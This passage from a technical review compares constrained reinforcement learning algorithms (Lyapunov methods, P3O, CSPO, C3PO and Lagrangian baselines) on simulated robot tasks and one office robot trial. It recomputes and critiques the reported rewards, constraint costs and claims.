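| HalfCheetah-Safe | Much lower return | Violations during training |
| Point-Gather | Much lower return | Violations during training |
| Ant-Gather | Much lower return | Violations during training |
| Point-Circle | Much higher return, more violations | Similar return and violations |

The Lyapunov methods did better in six of the eight comparisons. This count is somewhat generous, because where the Lagrangian method had a lower return, it may have been lower than only one of the two Lyapunov versions. Chow and colleagues state that, with PPO, the safe algorithms never violated the constraint during training on the three tasks where the Lagrangian method did.

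Action projection learned faster than parameter projection in many cases and had fewer constraint violations. Chow and colleagues attribute this to less conservative updates and smoother gradients. The result also fits the theory, since only action projection keeps a separate limit in every state. The experiments do not test these explanations against each other.

The DDPG versions usually learned faster, probably because they can reuse old data, while the PPO versions controlled harm better and could meet stricter limits. On the gathering tasks, the PPO limits were half the DDPG limits, so the two groups' violations are not directly comparable.

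All the curves come from the best settings found in a grid search. The search covered five main factors, which were learning rates, batch sizes, the weight of the regularisation term, and whether to use natural gradients and safeguard updates, as well as a parameter for estimating advantages. Trying just two values for each main factor would require 32 settings per algorithm. Chow and colleagues selected the best settings by return plus a "certain degree of constraint satisfaction", without giving a formula. Testing bad settings does no damage in a simulator, but each trial would add to the harm on a real robot.

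### Simulated navigation

Chow and colleagues also trained a simulated robot to drive to a goal 5 to 10 metres away in an office building. The robot receives the goal's relative position and laser-scanner measurements of the distances to obstacles. The constraint cost depends on the robot's speed when it hits something, so it may brush against a wall but should not ram it. A run succeeds if the robot reaches the goal before its total constraint cost reaches the limit of 100.

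The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the Lagrangian and unconstrained methods, but all the algorithms ended training with an average harm above the limit. Chow and colleagues attribute this to approximation errors, randomness in the environment, and a limit that was too strict. The experiment does not show whether any available policy could have met the limit, so it is unclear whether the violations are failures of the algorithms.

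The training curves must plot the constraint cost on a different scale from the printed formula. The formula divides the collision speed at each step by the length of the run, so the total is an average speed, and an indoor robot could hardly average 100 in any plausible unit.

The robot then drove in a second simulated building with about seven times the floor area, with goals up to 15 metres away. Success rates fell with distance for all methods. The Lyapunov methods succeeded more often than the others as the task became harder, and they caused less harm. This is evidence that the learned behaviour carries over to new surroundings, though the theory offers no guarantee outside the training environment.

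### P3O's scores

Zhang and colleagues tested P3O on two tasks with a single constraint each. AntCircle is the Circle task with a four-legged robot, which may spend up to 50 of its 1,000 steps outside the strip. In PointGather, a point mass collects apples in runs of 100 steps and may hit an average of 0.5 bombs per run. Each bomb also lowers the reward by 1, so even an unconstrained agent has a reason to avoid bombs.

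The three baselines were CPO, PPO with a learned Lagrange multiplier (PPO-Lagrangian) and FOCOPS. FOCOPS first computes the best next policy without regard to the network, then trains the network to match it. All four algorithms ran with five seeds for 10 million steps. The intervals are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Task and measure | P3O | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
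| AntCircle, reward | 253.92 ± 11.67 | 214.45 ± 26.32 | 189.82 ± 52.12 | 232.08 ± 19.87 |
| AntCircle, cost (limit 50) | 46.18 ± 7.49 | 57.66 ± 9.42 | 27.71 ± 7.33 | 34.50 ± 11.21 |
| PointGather, reward | 4.57 ± 0.54 | 3.11 ± 0.29 | 3.49 ± 0.33 | 3.14 ± 0.79 |
| PointGather, cost (limit 0.5) | 0.51 ± 0.10 | 0.73 ± 0.17 | 0.48 ± 0.09 | 0.51 ± 0.14 |

P3O has the highest average reward on both tasks. Zhang and colleagues understate most of its percentage gains, apparently because they divided the difference in reward by P3O's score instead of the competing method's. Dividing by P3O's score gives figures within about two percentage points of all six claims.

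| P3O's gain over | AntCircle, claimed | AntCircle, recomputed | PointGather, claimed | PointGather, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 15% | 18% | 34% | 47% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24% | 34% | 23% | 31% |
| FOCOPS | 9% | 9% | 31% | 46% |

The lead over FOCOPS on AntCircle is uncertain. The difference is 21.8, and combining the two intervals gives a margin of about 23 either way, so the true difference could be 0. The intervals may also be too narrow, because they come from only five seeds. If they were calculated from a normal distribution, the usual correction for small samples would make them about 1.4 times as wide.

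Zhang and colleagues write that P3O satisfies the hard constraint. On PointGather, however, its average cost was 0.51, above the limit of 0.5. The excess is far smaller than the margin of error, so the policy's true average cost could be on either side of the limit. Only PPO-Lagrangian averaged below the limit on this task. On AntCircle, P3O, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS averaged below the limit, and CPO exceeded it by 15 per cent.

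Part of P3O's advantage on AntCircle comes from using more of the budget. P3O used 92 per cent of it, compared with 69 per cent for FOCOPS and 55 per cent for PPO-Lagrangian. This is a merit, since unused budget usually means lost reward. But how much of the budget a method uses also depends on tuning, and the comparison uses a single starting value and learning rate for each competing method's multiplier.

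In further tests on AntCircle with several different limits, P3O's harm settled close to each one. On PointGoal, a navigation task from OpenAI's Safety Gym collection, CPO earned a high return but exceeded the limit of 25. Zhang and colleagues call that return "meaningless" and suspect that CPO's approximations caused the violation.

### Two constraints and several agents

In the navigation task with two constraints, an agent drives to a target among hazards, which it can pass through, and solid pillars. The limits are 25 for hazards and 20 for pillars. Zhang and colleagues compared unconstrained PPO with three versions of P3O, which penalised hazards only, pillars only, or both.

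Each version with one penalty met the limit it penalized and exceeded the other. The version with both penalties met both limits by the end of training but earned a lower return. At first its agent broke the hazard limit but rarely touched a pillar, because its early random movements didn't take it that far. As it learned to move faster, the pillar limit became harder to meet. A policy that is feasible at the start can therefore become infeasible because the agent gets better at its task, and P3O was able to correct this.

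In the multi-agent test, three agents moved to three targets in runs of 25 steps. Each collision between two agents added 1 to the shared constraint cost, which had a limit of 0.5 per run. The multi-agent version of P3O improved the team's reward while respecting the limit. The centralised version achieved a higher reward than the decentralised one and kept to the limit more strictly.

Neither test included another safe algorithm. The tests show that P3O can handle these problems, but not that it handles them better than a method with one learned multiplier per constraint would.

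### Harm at the end of training and on the way there

An average cost below the limit does not mean that every trained agent stays below it. On AntCircle, P3O's average cost is 46.18 ± 7.49, and the limit is 50. If the interval comes from five seeds and assumes a normal distribution, the costs of individual training runs have a standard deviation of about 8.5, and roughly one run in three would end above the limit. On PointGather, the same calculation puts slightly more than half of the runs above the limit. Anyone who trains a single agent with P3O would have to measure that agent's cost before relying on it.

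Final scores also leave out the harm done during training. On AntCircle, P3O collects 30 runs between updates. Suppose two algorithms both end at a cost of 46, and so look equally safe in a table of final scores, but one needs 10 updates to get within the budget and the other needs 100. If each exceeds the budget by 100 per run until then, the slower algorithm causes 270,000 more units of excess harm. For comparison, an agent that stayed exactly at the budget through all 10,000 training runs would cause 500,000 units in total.

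The learning curves in all three papers show average harm throughout training. Readers would also need the total harm above the budget in each training run to judge whether an agent could have learned on a real machine, but none of the papers tabulates that total.

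## Comparisons by other groups and trials on physical robots

In another group's tests, P3O stayed within the budget on more tasks than the usual primal-dual methods did, but on three tasks it earned only a small fraction of the reward that other methods earned within the same budget. Most of the evidence here comes from two papers that each propose a rival algorithm, so neither comparison is neutral, and neither includes a Lyapunov method. A Lyapunov policy drove a physical robot around an office, but it had apparently been trained in simulation.

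### P3O's costs and rewards on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues tested C3PO on eight simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with a budget of 25. They compared it with P3O, a smoothed variant of P3O called P2BPO, C3PO's forerunner C-TRPO, CPO, plain PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID. CPPO-PID is a primal-dual method whose multiplier responds to the current excess harm, the accumulated excess and any recent increase. The table below shows how well five of the eight algorithms kept to the budget.

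| Method | Tasks within budget | Average costs on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 6 of 8 | 27.0, 40.9 |
| C-TRPO | 6 of 8 | 25.3, 34.0 |
| CPPO-PID | 5 of 8 | 26.2, 26.5, 33.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 4 of 8 | 28.9, 31.7, 38.8, 39.2 |
| CPO | 3 of 8 | 25.1, 25.7, 28.2, 28.9, 33.5 |

The count is crude because CPO exceeded the budget on one task by only 0.1. But P3O's costs also had a smaller reported spread than PPO-Lagrangian's on seven of the eight tasks, which would matter to someone who can train only one agent. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, P3O's cost was 14.6 ± 1.6, while PPO-Lagrangian's was 38.8 ± 36.4.

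P3O's rewards vary much more between tasks. The next table covers the six tasks where P3O stayed within the budget, and compares its reward on each with the highest reward any method earned within the budget.

| Task | P3O's reward | Highest reward within budget | P3O's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3122 | 3122 (P3O) | 100% |
| Hopper | 1633 | 1674 (C3PO) | 98% |
| Humanoid | 5492 | 5877 (CPPO-PID) | 93% |
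| PointGoal | 5.7 | 19.3 (C-TRPO) | 30% |
| PointPush | 0.7 | 4.5 (C3PO) | 16% |
| RacecarCircle | 0.9 | 29.8 (CPO) | 3% |

P3O lost little or no reward on the three locomotion tasks, where the robot has to run without going too fast, but it barely learned the other three. Bad luck is unlikely to explain the results on PointGoal and RacecarCircle, because the spreads of only 0.3 and 0.1 mean that all five runs ended with similar scores.

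The exactness theorem does not explain these results either. C-TRPO reached a reward of 19.3 within the budget on PointGoal, so P3O stopped far from the minimum of its own objective. P3O also used 68 per cent of the harm budget on that task, so avoiding hazards does not fully explain its low reward.

A plausible explanation is that the harm gradient dominated early in training, before the agent had learned where the reward was. *SB-TRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which large penalties lead to overly cautious policies that do the task poorly, and the agent has trouble abandoning them once the penalties have grown, especially if the cost signal is sparse. Milosevic and colleagues ran P3O with its inventors' recommended settings, so their table does not show whether a smaller κ would have avoided the problem.

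### The same algorithm in two laboratories

Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with eleven other methods, including P3O, on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks, five for locomotion and four for navigation. Six of these tasks also appear in the C3PO experiments, and both studies used a budget of 25, five runs per task and 10 million training steps. Readers can therefore check how well one group's results for an algorithm match another's.

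| Task and method | Reward and cost, Milosevic and colleagues | Reward and cost, Belouadah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, P3O | 1633, 14.6 | 1255, 24.4 |
| Hopper, PPO-Lagrangian | 240, 38.8 | 607, 22.6 |
| HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian | 3033, 23.2 | 1841, 24.6 |
| PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian | 9.4, 22.5 | 21.8, 22.0 |
| PointGoal, CPPO-PID | 6.1, 21.8 | 6.4, 25.1 |
| PointGoal, C-TRPO | 19.3, 23.3 | 19.3, 24.8 |

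The two groups' results on PointGoal agree closely for C-TRPO and CPPO-PID, but not for PPO-Lagrangian. From one group to the other, PPO-Lagrangian's reward more than doubled on PointGoal and fell by 39 per cent on HalfCheetah. These gaps are larger than many of the differences between algorithms in either paper.

On Hopper, P3O stayed within the budget in both papers, but it earned 23 per cent less reward and caused more harm in the CSPO paper than in the other. In the CSPO paper it did better than PPO-Lagrangian but worse than CSPO, C-TRPO, CPPO-PID and EPO, the penalty method of Gao and colleagues. Belouadah and colleagues average results over the last 100 of 500 epochs, whereas Milosevic and colleagues evaluate the final policy. The software may also matter, because Belouadah and colleagues used OmniSafe, whose P3O code leaves out the factor 1 − γ and the clipping of the harm term. A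 low score for P3O in one paper is therefore weak evidence against the published algorithm.

### How CSPO corrects a violation

CSPO keeps a learned multiplier λ and adds a quadratic penalty that acts only above the budget. What is new is the weight on this penalty. If the current policy exceeds the budget by g, and the gradient of its harm with respect to the network's parameters has length G, then to first order the shortest step back to the budget has length g/G. CSPO uses the penalty

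(α/2) · (g⁺)² / G²,

where g⁺ is the positive part of g and α, between 0 and 1, is the share of the violation to remove. At the start of an update, the gradient of this penalty is exactly α times the shortest step back.

For example, suppose the harm is 35, the budget is 25 and G is 50. The shortest step has length (35 − 25)/50 = 0.2. With α = 0.3, the correction has length 0.06, which would lower the harm by 3. If G were 5, the correction for the same violation would be ten times as long, because changing the parameters would affect the harm less. In practice, the learning rate scales these steps down. Since the estimate of G is noisy, the algorithm also caps the weight and averages it over rounds.

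An original calculation on the two-route example shows what the penalty adds to a multiplier. The plain primal-dual method cycled between always taking the short route and never taking it. If the agent again optimises p fully in each round, CSPO with α = 0.85 settles into alternating between p = 0.5 and p = 0. The largest violation falls from 0.75 to 0.25, but the policy still swings because the penalty vanishes as soon as the agent is within the budget. Augmented proximal policy optimisation (APPO) uses a quadratic penalty that starts to act before the agent reaches the budget. With a penalty factor of 1 and a multiplier of 3.9, it moves to p = 0.35 and then to the optimal p = 0.25, where it stays.

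Real training takes many small steps instead of optimising fully in each round, and with small steps CSPO's swings would die out too. In the experiments, CSPO was over budget for fewer epochs than APPO on all nine tasks.

### What CSPO achieved

CSPO's average cost was within the budget on every task. EPO met the budget on eight tasks, C-TRPO on six, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID on five each, and IPO, the barrier method, on only one. Many of the misses were small. If a cost up to 5 per cent over the budget counts as a pass, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID rise to seven tasks each and EPO to nine.

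On HalfCheetah, CSPO earned a return of 2,008, and at least four methods earned more within the budget: FOCOPS (2,871), CPPO-PID (2,798), C-TRPO (2,749) and EPO (2,102). Belouadah and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that CSPO consistently earns the best returns on locomotion tasks. The claim that CSPO beats every other method on navigation holds only if one excludes policies over the budget. Even then, on each of the four navigation tasks, at least one method has a confidence interval that overlaps CSPO's. On PointGoal, for example, CSPO earned 23.79 ± 0.75 and APPO earned 23.12 ± 0.35.

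The paper also measures how the algorithms behave during training, which final scores don't show. Time to safety is the number of epochs, each 20,000 steps long, from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the budget. Another measure is the number of epochs over budget in the last 70 per cent of training, which covers about 350 epochs.

| Task | CSPO, time to safety | PPO-Lagrangian, time to safety | CSPO, epochs over budget | PPO-Lagrangian, epochs over budget |
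|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5.2 | 14.0 | 123 | 122 |
| Humanoid | 4.9 | 9.7 | 101 | 140 |
| Hopper | 2.3 | 20.7 | 13 | 83 |
| PointGoal | 3.1 | 7.1 | 66 | 112 |
| PointButton | 3.7 | 5.1 | 104 | 83 |
| CarButton | 4.5 | 11.8 | 116 | 214 |

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, usually in about half the time or less. Of the six methods in the paper's recovery table, CSPO was the fastest on six tasks and APPO on the other three. The table does not include P3O, so it provides no evidence on whether an exact penalty recovers more slowly.

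Faster recovery did not always mean less time over budget. On Ant, CSPO and PPO-Lagrangian both spent about 35 per cent of the later epochs in violation, though CSPO's violations were shorter and more frequent. CSPO's final average cost on Ant was 24.5, just below the limit, but this average does not show how often the agent exceeded the limit.

### The argument against fixed penalty factors

Belouadah and colleagues argue that penalty methods often need large or task-dependent factors, which make the gradient noisier and the policy too cautious. But P3O's factor does not have to be large if the Lagrange multiplier it must exceed is small.

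The point about task-dependence is better founded, since the multiplier differs between tasks and nobody knows it in advance. On Lee and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot, plain P3O needed a κ far above the recommended 20. On PointGoal and RacecarCircle, though, the recommended settings probably made the agent too cautious. If so, no single κ suits all these tasks, at least without the corrected normalisation that Lee and colleagues introduced.

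A short calculation of our own makes the argument about noise more precise. Let s² be the variance of the estimated harm gradient in one round, and let the correct multiplier be 4. A primal-dual method whose multiplier has settled at 4 adds a variance of 16s² to the policy update. P3O with κ = 20 adds 400s² when the penalty is on and nothing when it is off. Near the budget, the penalty has to be on in about a fifth of the rounds, so the average is 80s², five times as much as the primal-dual method adds. In general, the ratio is κ divided by the multiplier, so κ = 100 would add 25 times as much variance. Clipping and early stopping limit the effect, but setting κ far above the threshold to be safe still makes the updates noisier.

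The experiments in the CSPO paper do not fairly test the claim that P3O needs tuning, because they use κ = 20 for P3O on every task but set CSPO's parameter α to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. A fair comparison would tune κ too, for instance by running PointGoal with κ at 2, 5, 10 and 20. Belouadah and colleagues also tried a rule that sets α automatically from the size of the constraint violation. It kept to the budget about as well as the fixed values, but did not consistently improve the reward.

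### The case for a learned multiplier

Supporters of primal-dual methods accept that plain versions oscillate, but think better updates can fix this. CPPO-PID reacts sooner to a growing violation, while APPO and CSPO add a penalty that acts at once and let the multiplier adjust more slowly. The supporters' main argument is that training adjusts the multiplier to the right weight on harm, so the designer does not need to know that weight in advance for each new task. The methods also stay simple, with no projection or second-order optimisation.

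In the CSPO experiments, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was within 3 units of the budget of 25, above or below, on eight of the nine tasks. EPO, which has no multiplier, often left much more of the budget unused, with costs as low as 10.9. But PPO-Lagrangian gained only a modest advantage in reward from using more of the budget. On the five tasks where both methods stayed within the budget, it earned more on three and EPO earned more on two.

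A learned multiplier can also make an agent too cautious, so P3O's failure on navigation is not specific to fixed penalties. In the C3PO experiments, CPPO-PID earned 6.1 on PointGoal, close to P3O's 5.7, and its PointGoal result in the CSPO paper was almost the same. On CarGoal, CPPO-PID earned 6.2 while CSPO earned 27.1, and both stayed within the budget. A multiplier that rises too far early in training may stop an agent from learning the task in the same way as a fixed penalty.

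Methods that use a multiplier also need tuning. Belouadah and colleagues varied the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. PPO-Lagrangian often became too cautious when the starting value was large, and could stay over budget for long periods when it was small. This agrees with the criticism Zhang and colleagues made when they introduced P3O. CSPO was less sensitive, but a starting value of 0.1 still lowered its returns and left some of the budget unused.

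The best support for a multiplier comes from combining it with a penalty. CSPO with α = 0 is PPO-Lagrangian, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the penalty. CSPO with the penalty earned more on eight of the nine tasks, all except CarGoal, where PPO-Lagrangian was over budget. Some of these gains are within the margin of error. An exact penalty and a learned multiplier are perhaps better seen as complements, since the penalty takes effect in the round when the violation happens, while the multiplier gradually finds the weight that the penalty's designer would otherwise have to guess.

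### The missing Lyapunov methods

Neither paper includes safe DPI, safe DQN or the continuous-control versions of the Lyapunov method, and neither explains why. Practical difficulties are probably part of the reason. The Lyapunov theory requires a feasible starting policy, while P3O can start from an infeasible one. The 2018 algorithms also have to solve a linear programme in every sampled state, and action projection needs the baseline policy and a constraint network at every step. P3O adds only a loss term and a second value network to PPO.

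The need for a feasible starting policy is probably the least important of these obstacles. IPO also needs one and was still included in the CSPO comparison, and Chow and colleagues began their 2018 experiments with randomised policies. Research interest has also shifted to methods that combine Lyapunov functions with barrier functions, which Kushwaha and Biron find have been the most active part of this field since 2022. These methods usually aim at stability and at staying in a safe set, rather than at limiting the expected total of harm.

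CPO can stand in for one of the missing methods, the parameter projection of Chow and colleagues, because both use the same constraint. In the C3PO experiments, CPO exceeded the budget on five of eight tasks, though on two of them by less than 1 unit. Parameter projection lacks CPO's line search, so there is no reason to expect it to do better. No method in either table closely resembles action projection, which keeps a separate limit in every state and did better in its authors' own tests. Whether other groups would find the same advantage is an open question.

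### A robot in an office

The 2019 Lyapunov paper ends with a trial on a Fetch, a wheeled robot. Chow and colleagues used a policy trained with DDPG and action projection to drive the robot through an ordinary office with narrow corridors and people walking around. The robot had no map and used the same kinds of measurements as in the simulated navigation task. It drove 12 routes five times each, about 500 metres in total.

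Chow and colleagues report that the robot robustly avoided fixed obstacles and people. Several times, when it could not find a clear path, it stopped instead of squeezing past an obstacle, which they describe as the behaviour they wanted. Unlike in simulation, the robot also wobbled, probably because its wheels slipped on the floor.

The trial shows that the learned behaviour can work on a physical robot, but it provides little quantitative evidence about safety. Its description includes no collision count or measured constraint cost. Even if none of the 60 drives had ended in a serious collision, the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent. The trial used only this policy, so it cannot show whether a Lagrangian policy would have done worse or whether the safety layer made the robot stop.

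The wheel slip also matters for the theory because a Lyapunov limit depends on the harm that follows each action, and the constraint network learned to estimate that harm from simulated wheels. On a slippery floor, the same command may bring the robot closer to a wall than it would in simulation, so a limit that held there can fail without the network's estimates showing it.

The robot seems to have learned in simulation. The training environment that Chow and colleagues describe is a simulated area of 22 by 18 metres, and the office trial used an already trained policy. Yet they stress that safety during training is critical because, with limited data, engineers in practice run intermediate policies on the real robot to collect more.

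Milosevic and colleagues distinguish between safe exploration, where the agent must respect the constraint throughout training, and safe convergence, where only the final policy must. Training in simulation requires only safe convergence. The Lyapunov method's main claimed advantage is safe exploration, since every intermediate policy is meant to be feasible, but the office trial did not test this.

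Learning on a physical robot would be a far harder test for any of these algorithms. The simulated comparisons use 10 million steps per run, which would take a robot making 20 decisions per second almost six days of continuous driving. The robot would also do real damage whenever it was over budget, and CSPO on Ant was over budget in about a third of the later epochs. Methods that reuse old data, such as the DDPG versions of the Lyapunov algorithms, could shorten the training time considerably. Kushwaha and Biron nevertheless conclude that the main obstacle to scaling up both Lyapunov and barrier methods is still deployment in systems that have many dimensions or only partial information about their surroundings. A robot that navigates an office by laser alone has only partial information.
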